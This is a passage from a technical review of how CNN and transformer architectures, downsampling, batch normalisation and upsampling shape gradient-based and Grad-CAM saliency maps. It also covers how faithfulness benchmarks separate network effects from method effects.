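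In small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, depth hardly changed the frequencies. Skip connections had a slight effect, while batch normalisation generally made the maps much grainier. Mehrpanah and colleagues point out the tension with the earlier theory. It isn't necessarily a contradiction, since their standard network for these photographs had only five layers, and an effect that builds up over dozens of layers may not show at that depth. (Depth did make input gradients vary more between training runs in the small networks of Woerl and colleagues, but that is a different kind of noise.)

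The activation function mattered more. Replacing ReLU with softplus, its smooth version, cut the average frequency by almost half, from 0.390 to 0.202 in their units. To keep the comparison fair, they stopped training both kinds of network at the same accuracy. Across ten random starts on each dataset, smoother activation functions consistently gave smoother maps.

These results don't settle whether VGG or ResNet should have grainier maps. ResNet has skip connections and batch normalisation, and the original VGG has neither. If skip connections make maps slightly smoother and batch normalisation makes them much grainier, a trained ResNet could well have the grainier maps. A VGG with batch normalisation would be a better comparison for ResNet.

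The prediction about SmoothGrad has slightly more support. SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency by 27 per cent in the plain Imagenette network but by only 6 per cent in a pretrained ResNet-50. This evidence is weak because the two networks differ in many other ways, including their training data.

### How downsampling leaves a grid

When a layer shrinks the feature maps, the backward pass must spread a small grid of signals over a larger one. Shu (2026) explains in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* that, for a convolution with a stride of 2, this amounts to inserting zeros between the signals and then applying the filter. If the filter fills the gaps unevenly, it produces a repeating pattern.

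The table shows what four neighbouring pixels with values 3, 5, 2 and 1 receive if every output has a signal of 1. The table's last row assumes that the pixels lie in the middle of a longer row of pixels.

| Operation, stride 2 | Gradient at the four pixels |
|---|---|
| Average pooling, width 2 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Max pooling, width 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Convolution with weight 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Convolution with weights 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
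| Convolution with weights 1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

Average pooling spreads the signal evenly. Max pooling passes all of it to the largest value in each window, so in two dimensions three positions out of four receive none. The resulting pattern is irregular because the position of the largest value depends on the image. The convolutions give a regular pattern, even in the last row, where all the weights are equal.

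VGG downsamples only by max pooling, so its maps should have irregular speckle. ResNet's strided convolutions should add a regular grid. DenseNet uses average pooling between its blocks, but it starts with the same strided convolution and max pooling as ResNet. These layers are nearest the image and leave the finest pattern, so ResNet's and DenseNet's maps might look alike up close.

This may be the grid that Nie and colleagues saw in ResNet-50 maps. They suspected that skip connections caused it, and they could still be partly right, because where a ResNet shrinks its feature maps, the 1×1 convolution in the skip connection has a stride of 2 and reaches only one position in four, as in the third row of the table.

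### Swapping the pooling layers

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the gradient's share of high frequencies at each layer as it passed backwards through VGG16 and ResNet50V2. The share jumped at each max-pooling layer. In VGG16, the convolutions between pooling layers then smoothed the gradient again, while in ResNet50V2 the other layers made little difference.

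Untrained copies of both networks showed almost the same profile, so training isn't the cause. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling, the high frequencies fell clearly in both. The VGG16 result is more informative because pooling is the only downsampling in that network. In ResNet50V2 they also replaced the strided convolutions, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

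They also varied the stride of VGG16's max pooling. A stride of 1, which doesn't shrink the feature maps, gave saliency maps with fewer high frequencies than a stride of 2, but increasing the stride from 2 to 4 made no clear difference. This suggests that skipping positions matters more than choosing the largest value, though changing the stride also changes the input to every later layer.

Muzellec and colleagues then removed the high frequencies with a filter whose cut-off they tuned for each network and saliency method. They measured faithfulness by subtracting the deletion test's score from the insertion test's. These tests track the network's confidence as pixels are deleted or added in order of importance. For input gradients, filtering raised the faithfulness score from 0.18 to about 0.28 on ResNet50V2 and from −0.01 to 0.06 on the convolutional ConvNeXt, but only from 0.09 to 0.10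 on a vision transformer. They attribute the transformer's small gain to its lack of pooling and strides. But cutting an image into patches is equivalent to a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch, so a transformer's maps could still have a coarse grid.

Later work has built on *Saliency Strikes Back*, which appeared before 2025. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same filter and repeats the explanation about pooling. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) smooths the feature maps inside the network with a Gaussian filter during adversarial training. This made gradient-based maps more stable in ResNet and VGG16.

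### Replacing the strided convolutions

*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) examines strided convolutions in ResNets. In its example, a 2×2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 is applied to a 16×16 image of ones. With a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in each 2×2 block and 1 at the other three.

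They tried three ways to remove the pattern:

- The surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two ordinary convolutions and a bilinear downsampling step between them, trained to give the same output.
- The backward method keeps the network but averages four copies of the gradient at each strided convolution, shifted by 0 or 1 pixels in each direction.
- The forward method averages over four shifted inputs when the network computes its output, which gives the same averaging on the way back.

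They left the first strided convolution in place and computed maps for the hidden layers after it. They rescaled each map, then measured its noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values. The table gives the reduction in noise for the gradient, averaged over layers.

| Network | Surrogate | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 21.5% |
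| ResNet-50 | 8.2% | 13.2% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 14.1% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| ResNet-18, tumour detection | 16.9% | 27.2% | 28.7% |
| Average | 12.6% | 19.5% | 21.8% |

The larger reductions are not better evidence, because averaging four shifted copies blurs any map. It would lower the total variation of even pure noise by 29 per cent. The forward method also changes the network's predictions, and it lowered ResNet-34's accuracy from 73.3 to 53.3 per cent.

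The surrogate is more convincing because it barely changed accuracy, which was 73.1 per cent for ResNet-34 and 76.1 per cent for ResNet-50. The rest of each network kept its weights. Changing only how a network downsamples can therefore make its maps smoother with little change in accuracy. The effect is modest, however, and it concerns hidden layers. Herdt and colleagues saw strong checkerboards in the hidden layers of ResNet-34, but its maps at the input looked smooth with or without the changes.

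### Texture can affect a map's score

Herdt and colleagues also randomised ResNet-34 from the output layer down. They made maps at an early layer with DeepLift, a method related to gradient times input, and scored them with the deletion test, where a faster fall in confidence counts as better. The scores got considerably worse as more layers were randomised, but even the fully random network did slightly better than a map of random noise. They concluded that the architecture has some influence on the result.

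One possible reason is that the random network's map still follows features of the image, such as edges, and deleting edges harms any classifier. Another possible reason is the map's texture alone. Muzellec and colleagues scored 1,000 meaningless maps with one soft blob in a random place, and 1,000 more with the same values scattered over the image. In the deletion test, where lower is better, the blobs scored 0.205 and the scattered maps 0.138, almost as good as real input gradients at 0.127. An architecture with grainier maps could therefore score better at deletion without being better at marking relevant pixels.

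### What enlargement does to a Grad-CAM map

Grad-CAM averages each feature map's gradients over all positions to get a single weight, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, so a checkerboard in the gradient doesn't reach the Grad-CAM map. The map's texture comes instead from enlarging a coarse grid.

For a 224-pixel photograph, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 halve the grid five times, down to 7×7. VGG-16 halves it four times before its last convolution, down to 14×14, and pools once more afterwards. SqueezeNet also downsamples four times, but without padding, so the grid loses a little at the border. In version 1.1 it shrinks from 224 to 111, 55, 27 and 13.

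If one cell has a score of 1 and all the others 0, bilinear enlargement turns it into a spot that is brightest at the cell's centre and fades to zero at the centres of the neighbouring cells.

| | VGG-16 | SqueezeNet 1.1 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last grid | 14×14 | 13×13 | 7×7 | 7×7 |
| Number of cells | 196 | 169 | 49 | 49 |
| Width of the smallest spot | 32 pixels | 34 pixels | 64 pixels | 64 pixels |
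| Shift caused by enlargement | none | up to 8 pixels outwards | 15.5 pixels right and down | 1.5 pixels right and down |

The smallest spot in a ResNet-50 map is twice as wide as in a VGG-16 map and covers four times the area, even if both networks respond to the same detail.

The shift in the last row arises because resizing software usually treats the cells as equal tiles covering the photograph, so it places the centre of the first of ResNet-50's seven columns 16 pixels from the left edge. But with ResNet's padding and strides, the receptive fields of that column are centred on the leftmost pixel, and those of later columns on every 32nd pixel after it. The map therefore appears about half a cell too far to the right and too low. DenseNet-121 has the same grid but almost no shift, because its average pooling treats both sides equally. These are geometric centres, and trained filters that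 weight one side more heavily could shift the effective centres.

Enlargement also makes a similarity score look more certain than it is. An enlarged ResNet-50 map has 50,176 pixels but only 49 independent values at most. Between two unrelated random orderings of n values, the rank correlation has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 0.14 for 49 values, 0.07 for 196 and 0.004 for 50,176. A correlation of 0.2 between two ResNet-50 maps of one photograph could easily be chance, although it would look highly significant if every pixel counted as a separate observation.

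Shrinking the finer map is safer than enlarging the coarser one. Averaging 2×2 blocks of a VGG-16 map gives exactly 7×7 cells, but SqueezeNet's 13 columns don't divide evenly. One could also take the ResNet-50 map from an earlier layer with a 14×14 grid, but a difference between the two networks' maps could come from the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues found that this choice made a difference in DenseNet-201.

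## Does the network's function differ, or only the way the method reads it?

Two architectures can give different maps because they respond differently to the image, or because the saliency method uses their internal layers differently. Both causes may contribute to differences between VGG and ResNet maps. Researchers can separate them by changing a network's layers without changing its function, or by using a method that needs only the network's inputs and outputs.

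### Equal functions, unequal maps

A saliency method with implementation invariance gives identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function. To show how methods can lack it, Sundararajan and colleagues use a pair of tiny networks with two inputs:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

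When x₁ is at least 1, the two expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal. When x₁ is below 1, both outputs are zero. So f and g are the same function, although one subtracts the 1 after the first ReLU and the other before it.

The table shows the scores for x₁ and x₂ at the input (3, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated gradients and DeepLift use (0, 0) as the baseline.

| Method | Scores in f | Scores in g |
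|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| DeepLift | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

DeepLift replaces the slope of each ReLU with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input between the baseline and the actual image. In f, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the ratio is ½ and x₁ gets 3 × ½ = 1.5. In g, the outer ratio is 1, but the ReLU around x₁ − 1 has a ratio of ⅔, so x₁ gets 3 × ⅔ = 2. Ordinary derivatives avoid this problem because the chain rule gives the same total derivative however the calculation is split into steps.

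Even when two networks get the same map, the map can be wrong. Guided backpropagation drops the negative signal that arrives at ReLU(x₂), so it gives x₂ a score of zero in both networks, although raising x₂ lowers the output.

The problem can also arise within one architecture. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a network often has more weights than its function requires, so two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. A method without implementation invariance might then give different maps for the two networks.

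### Folding batch normalisation into a convolution

Real networks offer a similar case. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step that turns a convolution's output z into u = γ(z − m)/s + β. Software often folds this step into the convolution to save time. If the convolution has weights w and bias b, the folded one has

$$w'=\frac{\gamma}{s}\,w,\qquad b'=\frac{\gamma}{s}(b-m)+\beta$$

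and its output is u. The network's function hasn't changed, so neither has the input gradient.

Grad-CAM can change if one computes it at the convolution's output, because that output used to be z and is now u. Let a_k be the mean gradient of the logit with respect to u in feature map k. By the chain rule, the mean gradient with respect to z is a_kγ_k/s_k. The two maps are therefore

$$L_{\text{separate}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(G),\qquad L_{\text{folded}}=\mathrm{ReLU}(G+C)$$

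$$G=\sum_k a_k\frac{\gamma_k}{s_k}z^k,\qquad C=\sum_k a_k\Big(\beta_k-\frac{\gamma_k m_k}{s_k}\Big)$$

Because C is the same at every position, folding keeps the order of the cells that stay positive but moves the threshold below which Grad-CAM sets a cell to zero.

Suppose one feature map has four positions, with γ = s = 1, β = 0 and m = 4, and the logit is the sum of the values after the ReLU. The ReLU passes only the last position, so the mean gradient is ¼.

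| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution's output, separate normalisation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Convolution's output, folded | −3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM, separate normalisation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Grad-CAM, folded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

One network's Grad-CAM map spreads over the whole row, while the other's marks a single position. Computing Grad-CAM after the ReLU removes this difference, because both networks have the values 0, 0, 0 and 2 there. A comparison of a VGG without batch normalisation and a ResNet with it should therefore use feature maps from after the ReLU.

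Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has more trouble with batch normalisation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) notes that one can merge the normalisation with a neighbouring layer or replace it with a 1×1 convolution, and that some forms of LRP may then distribute the scores differently.

Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*. Folding is easy in ResNet, where normalisation directly follows a convolution. In DenseNet, normalisation comes before the ReLU and acts on feature maps from many earlier layers, each of which also feeds other layers. Pahde and colleagues therefore swapped the order of the normalisation and the ReLU, adjusted the ReLU's threshold, and folded the normalisation into the next convolution.

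The faithfulness score is the average fall in the network's output as regions are blurred in order of importance, so higher is better. Excitation Backprop is a form of LRP that keeps only positive contributions, and LRP-ε+ uses different rules in different layers.

| | Excitation Backprop, original | Excitation Backprop, folded | LRP-ε+, original | LRP-ε+, folded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
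| ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

With the original layers, DenseNet-121 scored below ResNet-18 on both methods. After folding, it scored above ResNet-18 on both, although neither network's function had changed. Someone who compared only the original networks might have blamed DenseNet's concatenated connections for a problem in the method. Folding doesn't always raise the score. With another set of LRP rules, it lowered EfficientNet-B0's score from 0.29 to 0.20.

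The comparisons between rows are less reliable than those within a row, since the networks also differ in confidence.

### Scores for pixels the network can't use

Grad-CAM has a further weakness that depends on the classifier head. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) demonstrated it in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a VGG-like network that cannot use the bottom of the image. In the first fully connected layer, they permanently set to zero all weights attached to the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of the last feature maps. Because receptive fields overlap, the remaining rows still depend on much of the lower half of the image, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 per cent of the image, have no effect on the output.

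The network still classified 66.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 per cent for an unmasked copy. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 test images. Each image had one animal in the usable part and another of the same class in the unusable strip at the bottom. They made the images in one set by joining parts of two photographs, and those in the other with an image generator. For each saliency map, they divided the norm of the scores in the unusable strip by the norm of the whole map.

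Grad-CAM averaged 22.7 per cent on the joined photographs and 21.6 per cent on the generated images. The correct value is zero, which only HiResCAM achieved, and a map with equal scores everywhere would have 49 per cent. Five related methods also gave positive scores to the strip, including Score-CAM (19.9 and 18.5 per cent) and Eigen-CAM (51.7 and 55.8 per cent).

Grad-CAM can give a high score to a cell that doesn't affect the logit, because it uses one weight for a whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, 2 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the logit equals the top value. The gradients are 1 and 0, and their mean is ½. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by ½, which gives 1 and 1.5, so the bottom cell gets the higher score. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 2 and 0.

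The input gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad are also exactly zero in the unusable strip, because changing those pixels doesn't change the output.

This error can affect a comparison between VGG and ResNet. ResNet's head gives every cell of a feature map the same gradient, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map up to a constant factor. In VGG the gradient varies from cell to cell, and Grad-CAM loses that variation by averaging. Grad-CAM can therefore accurately show the last step of ResNet's calculation but not of VGG's. Repeating the comparison with HiResCAM would show how much of the difference between the two networks' maps comes from the averaging.

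Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for untrained networks with one convolution, max pooling and one linear layer whose lower half is masked. With V filters, where V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at a position is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert \mathbf m\rVert_2$$

where **m** is the image patch at that position, τ is the standard deviation of the weights, and h×w and h′×w′ are the grid sizes before and after pooling. The bound grows with the brightness of the patch, even where the network cannot use it.

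The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiment with the trained VGG, because the final ReLU guarantees a positive average. Before the ReLU, the score at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive, so an unusable bright patch gets a score of zero in about half of random draws.

### Giving one network another's regions

If two maps can differ for reasons unrelated to the networks' functions, one can instead test whether the regions marked for one network are enough for another to classify the image. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) tried this in *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*. They multiplied photographs by saliency maps from EfficientNet-B7 (a convolutional network) or a vision transformer, then gave the masked photographs to the smaller EfficientNet-B6 and B5.

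The researchers used Grad-CAM and Soundness Saliency, which searches for a mask that preserves the network's prediction when pixels from other images replace everything outside the mask. The table shows how many percentage points each network's accuracy fell from its level on the full photographs.

| Source of the maps | Method | Loss in the source network | Loss in B6 | Loss in B5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
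| EfficientNet-B7 | Soundness Saliency | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Grad-CAM | 19.6 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Vision transformer | Soundness Saliency | 1.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 31.4 | 31.7 | 33.8 |

Replacing Soundness Saliency with Grad-CAM lowered scores by at least 15 points in every case. Giving the marked regions to another network instead of the source network never lowered scores by more than about three extra points. Kadir and colleagues conclude that different architectures learn shared features from the same data.

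The test doesn't support much more than that. It had no control with random regions, so a mask that leaves most of the photograph visible would pass no matter which regions it marked. EfficientNet-B5, B6 and B7 are also three sizes of one design, and the study included no VGG, ResNet or DenseNet. Jiang and colleagues' cross-testing also showed that sufficient regions need not be the same regions.

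### One method for every architecture

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) separated the network from the method more directly in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained four networks to recognise nine defect patterns on silicon wafers, using 172,950 labelled wafer maps resized to 64×64 pixels. Two of the networks were convolutional, a DenseNet121 and a ResNet18 with extra modules (CBAM) that reweight its feature maps. The others were ViT-Tiny, a plain vision transformer, and Swin-Tiny, a transformer whose grid shrinks from stage to stage as in a convolutional network.

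The first saliency maps came from methods suited to each network's design. ViT-Tiny's maps came from Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of all the layers to trace how much each patch contributes to the output. The other three networks' maps came from Grad-CAM.

Then all four got RISE, which uses nothing from inside the network. RISE multiplies the image x by thousands of random masks M_i, records the probability f_c of the class each time, and averages the masks with those probabilities as weights:

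$$E_{\text{RISE}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_c(x\odot M_i)\,M_i$$

Jia and colleagues used 4,000 masks, each made by enlarging a random 8×8 grid. They scored the maps with the deletion test, where a lower score is better. The table covers 198 wafers and one training run per network.

| | Own method, pixels set to zero | RISE, pixels set to zero | Random order, pixels set to zero | Own method, pixels blurred |
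|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.480 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.475 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18 with CBAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.498 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.508 | 0.681 |

When each network was explained with its own method, ViT-Tiny's saliency maps looked far more faithful than the others'. The networks ranked in the same order in every training run and on the 140 wafers that all four classified correctly. When RISE was used for all four, the gap between the best and worst networks shrank from 0.32 to 0.04, so most of the original gap came from the methods.

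For the two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet121, deleting pixels in the order Grad-CAM ranked them was no better than deleting them in random order. ResNet18's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for every kind of defect. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM's maps are computed on a very coarse grid. On a 64-pixel image, Swin-Tiny's last stage has only 2×2 cells, and the usual downsampling would leave ResNet18 and DenseNet121 with 2×2 as well, so a map can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer.

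The coarse grid can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM also did badly (0.492) on ViT-Tiny, which has 16×16 patches. Attention weights from the last layer alone scored 0.367, averaged over three training runs. Scores for one architecture thus ranged from about 0.09 to 0.49, depending on the method.

RISE has an advantage in the deletion test because its masks also set pixels to zero, so it measures almost the same thing that the test scores. Zero is the value of the background around the wafer in these images, so setting a pixel to zero is a reasonable way to remove it.

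When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, the order largely reversed. Both convolutional networks did better than both transformers, and ViT-Tiny's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693. Blurring may leave part of a defect's pattern in place, while setting a few small patches to zero completely removes the evidence in them, which favours the sparse maps of Attention Rollout. Jia and colleagues tried blurring only with each network's own method, so the results don't show whether the gap stays closed under RISE.

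The gap did not close on a second dataset, which contained photographs of good and defective manufactured products. The networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and had one training run each. RISE scores ranged from 0.656 for ViT-Tiny to 0.938 for DenseNet121, and finer masks gave no consistent improvement. Grad-CAM beat RISE by a wide margin on ResNet18, Swin-Tiny and DenseNet121. Pretraining may have given these networks more varied functions than training from scratch on simple wafer patterns did. A product with black patches may also still look defective, which would keep the confidence high regardless of deletion order.

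### Deleting one patch at a time

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to formal requirements like implementation invariance because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty method from a faulty network or from the effects of unnatural test images. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) addressed the problem of unnatural images in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* and made scores comparable between networks.

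Their in-domain single-deletion score starts by dividing each photograph into 16 patches. For patch m, let A_m be the sum of the map's scores in it and d_m the fall in the logit when that patch alone is deleted. The score is the rank correlation between the two, averaged over N photographs:

$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\Big((A_{n,1},\dots,A_{n,16}),\,(d_{n,1},\dots,d_{n,16})\Big),\qquad d_{n,m}=S_c(x_n)-S_c(x_n^{-m})$$

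Here x_n^{−m} is photograph n without patch m. A perfect map scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0. The score depends only on the order of the falls, so a network can't improve it just by being more or less confident.

Hesse and colleagues first trained each pretrained network for another 30 epochs with one patch missing from half of the training images, so that the networks would have seen deletions before the test. The mix of full and altered images matches the test, which compares each of the 16 deletions with the full photograph. The missing patch is chosen at random, so its position carries no information about the class.

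The extra training changed ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 76.1 to 76.9 per cent, and its Grad-CAM maps changed by 0.047 on average, compared with a difference of 0.193 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But the extra training changed which method scored highest. Grad-CAM scored highest on the original ResNet-50, at 0.342, but after the extra training it scored 0.236, and a version of integrated gradients with a uniform baseline scored highest, at 0.255.

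Hesse and colleagues then compared designs:

- Most methods were more faithful on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, and less faithful on the vision transformer ViT-B/16.
- Faithfulness fell with depth, from ResNet-18 through ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 to ResNet-152. It also fell with depth among the VGGs.
- Almost all methods were less faithful on a wider ResNet-50.
- Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 made every method they examined more faithful, and also removing the bias terms helped almost all of them further. The results for VGG-16 were similar.

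Batch normalisation might explain part of the difference between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The original VGG-16 lacks it, and removing it from ResNet-50 moves the scores towards those of VGG-16.

Biases matter for a reason that one can work out. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input value doubles the logit, and it follows that

$$S_c(x)=\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

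In a ReLU network without biases, the scores from gradient times input add up to the whole logit. With biases, part of the logit comes from constants that belong to no pixel. The stored means and learned shifts of batch normalisation act as biases too, so removing the normalisation layers also removes some of these constants.

Pahde and colleagues folded batch normalisation into other layers and kept the network's function fixed, so any change in the maps came from the method. Hesse and colleagues compared separately trained networks with different functions. Folding can't change a map from integrated gradients, so where that method became more faithful without batch normalisation, the network's function must have been different.

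Their accuracy figures suggest what that difference might be. For each photograph, they deleted the patch whose loss hurt the network most.

| Network | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, worst patch deleted | Loss in points | Faithfulness compared with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.6% | 43.4% | 27.1 | higher |
| VGG-16 | 72.1% | 46.3% | 25.8 | higher |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.1% | 49.3% | 25.8 | higher |
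| ResNet-50 | 76.9% | 54.0% | 23.0 | – |
| ResNet-101 | 77.9% | 55.9% | 22.0 | lower |
| ResNet-152 | 78.8% | 57.5% | 21.3 | lower |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 57.7% | 20.8 | lower |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.7% | 64.6% | 18.2 | lower |

Compared with ResNet-50, every network that lost more had more faithful maps, and those that lost less had less faithful ones. If the rest of the image can make up for a missing patch, each patch has a small effect that depends on what the other patches contain. A map can't show this dependence because it gives each patch one fixed score.

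BagNet-33 lost only 13 points but scored 0.797, by far the highest in the study, which shows that small losses aren't a problem in themselves. BagNet adds up separate evidence from small pieces of the image, so the pieces can't compensate for each other in complicated ways.

These results have the usual weakness of relying on a single pretrained network per design. Hesse and colleagues repeated the extra training of ResNet-50 with five random seeds and got almost identical scores, but all five copies started from the same pretrained weights.

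### Why width can help repeatability but not faithfulness

Woerl and colleagues found that input gradients varied less between training runs in wider networks, while Hesse and colleagues found that width made maps less faithful. These results are compatible because different training runs can produce similar maps that are unfaithful.

Suppose that a patch's score in one run is d + b + ε. Here d is the true effect of deleting the patch, b is an error that all runs share, and ε is an error specific to the run. The shared error could arise because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, whereas deleting a patch is a large one. If the three parts are independent, with variances σ_d², σ_b² and σ_ε², the expected correlations are

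$$\text{between runs: }\frac{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{with deletion: }\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

Adding filters averages out ε but does not remove b. If a wider network also makes up for missing patches more easily, deleting patches has a smaller effect. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

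| | σ_d² | σ_b² | σ_ε² | Correlation between runs | Correlation with deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow network | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Wide network | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

The maps become more repeatable but less faithful. The wide ResNet-50 had a smaller loss in the deletion experiment than the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the explanation, though the difference is small, at about two points.

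SmoothGrad gives a similar contrast. In Woerl and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding it to integrated gradients made the maps of all three architectures at least slightly more repeatable. On Hesse and colleagues' ResNet-50, it cut the faithfulness of integrated gradients from 0.196 to 0.049.

However, the evidence on width comes from very different networks. Woerl and colleagues varied the width of very small networks, while Hesse and colleagues compared two large ImageNet networks. Researchers could measure both properties on the same maps by training ResNets of several widths, with several runs per width.

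## How can architecture, weights and data be varied separately in one experiment?

An experiment can separate the effects of architecture, weights and data by testing several architectures in the same three training states, with several runs in each state, and computing every network's saliency maps for the same images. No published study seems to have done all of this, though several have done parts of it.

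### The full design

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Architecture | VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, SqueezeNet |
| Training state | random weights, shuffled labels, true labels |
| Runs | 10 for each architecture and state |
| Images | 500, the same for every network |
| Saliency method | input gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, RISE |

The design requires 120 networks, 80 of which need training, and produces 240,000 maps. RISE is included because it uses only a network's inputs and outputs, but it needs thousands of forward passes per map, so it may have to be run on fewer images.

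Each run can start from one saved set of random weights. One copy stays untrained as the random network, a second is trained on shuffled labels, and a third is trained on true labels. A trained network may resemble its own starting weights more than other random networks of the same architecture, so the comparisons below should leave out pairs of networks that started from the same weights.

Training enough networks for such an experiment is feasible. In *Partial Convolution based Padding*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018) trained two VGGs and three ResNets on the full ImageNet dataset, each with four kinds of padding and five runs per kind, for a total of 100 networks. They measured accuracy and computed no saliency maps, but their experimental design is close to the one needed here.

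### Matching the recipe and the accuracy

All the architectures should be trained with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule, image alterations and number of epochs. Liu and colleagues managed this for VGG and ResNet by using VGGs with batch normalisation, which are less sensitive to the learning rate and the starting weights. Using these VGGs also removes one difference between the two families. Like the original VGG, the published SqueezeNet has no batch normalisation, so it would need the same addition.

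Training different architectures with the same recipe doesn't make them equally accurate. VGG-16 averaged 73.7 per cent and ResNet-50 76.1 per cent, with standard deviations between runs of only 0.24 and 0.09 points respectively. One remedy is to stop training every network at the same accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this when they compared activation functions, stopping at 60 per cent on Imagenette, 70 on CIFAR-10 and 80 on FashionMNIST. When they removed the cap and trained for about 200 epochs, the networks ended at different accuracies, and the link between smooth activation functions and smooth maps became less clear.

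A cap stops the network that learns faster earlier in training, and it leaves both networks performing too poorly for practical use. As with shuffled labels, the remedy is to compare the maps at equal numbers of epochs too.

### Making the maps comparable

Every saliency map of an image should explain the same class, because a network's maps for two classes can differ. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) tests for this difference by comparing the map for the true class with the map for a random one. The true label is the natural choice for all networks. For networks trained on shuffled labels, however, the true label is meaningful only on training images that kept their label in the shuffle, so the 500 images should come from that group. A second set of unseen images can then check whether the results for random and true-label networks depend on using training images.

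The maps should also have the same resolution. The coarsest Grad-CAM grid among the four architectures is 7×7, so the finer maps should be averaged down to it, after correcting the half-cell shift in ResNet-50's maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) applies a common 16×16 partition to Grad-CAM maps from ResNet-50 and Inception v3, and its correlations between region scores were stable across training seeds. But a 16×16 partition of a 7×7 map would mostly repeat the same values.

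For gradient maps, averaging absolute scores is better because positive and negative scores would cancel within a cell. Averaging also removes speckle and checkerboards, so texture has to be measured separately on the full-size maps.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented rank correlations between maps of the same image, averaged over images and pairs of networks. "Trained" means trained on true labels.

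| Pair of networks | Same architecture | Different architectures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trained | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both random | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One trained, one random | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last row shows that training changed the architecture effect, even though its size is 0.20 both before and after training.

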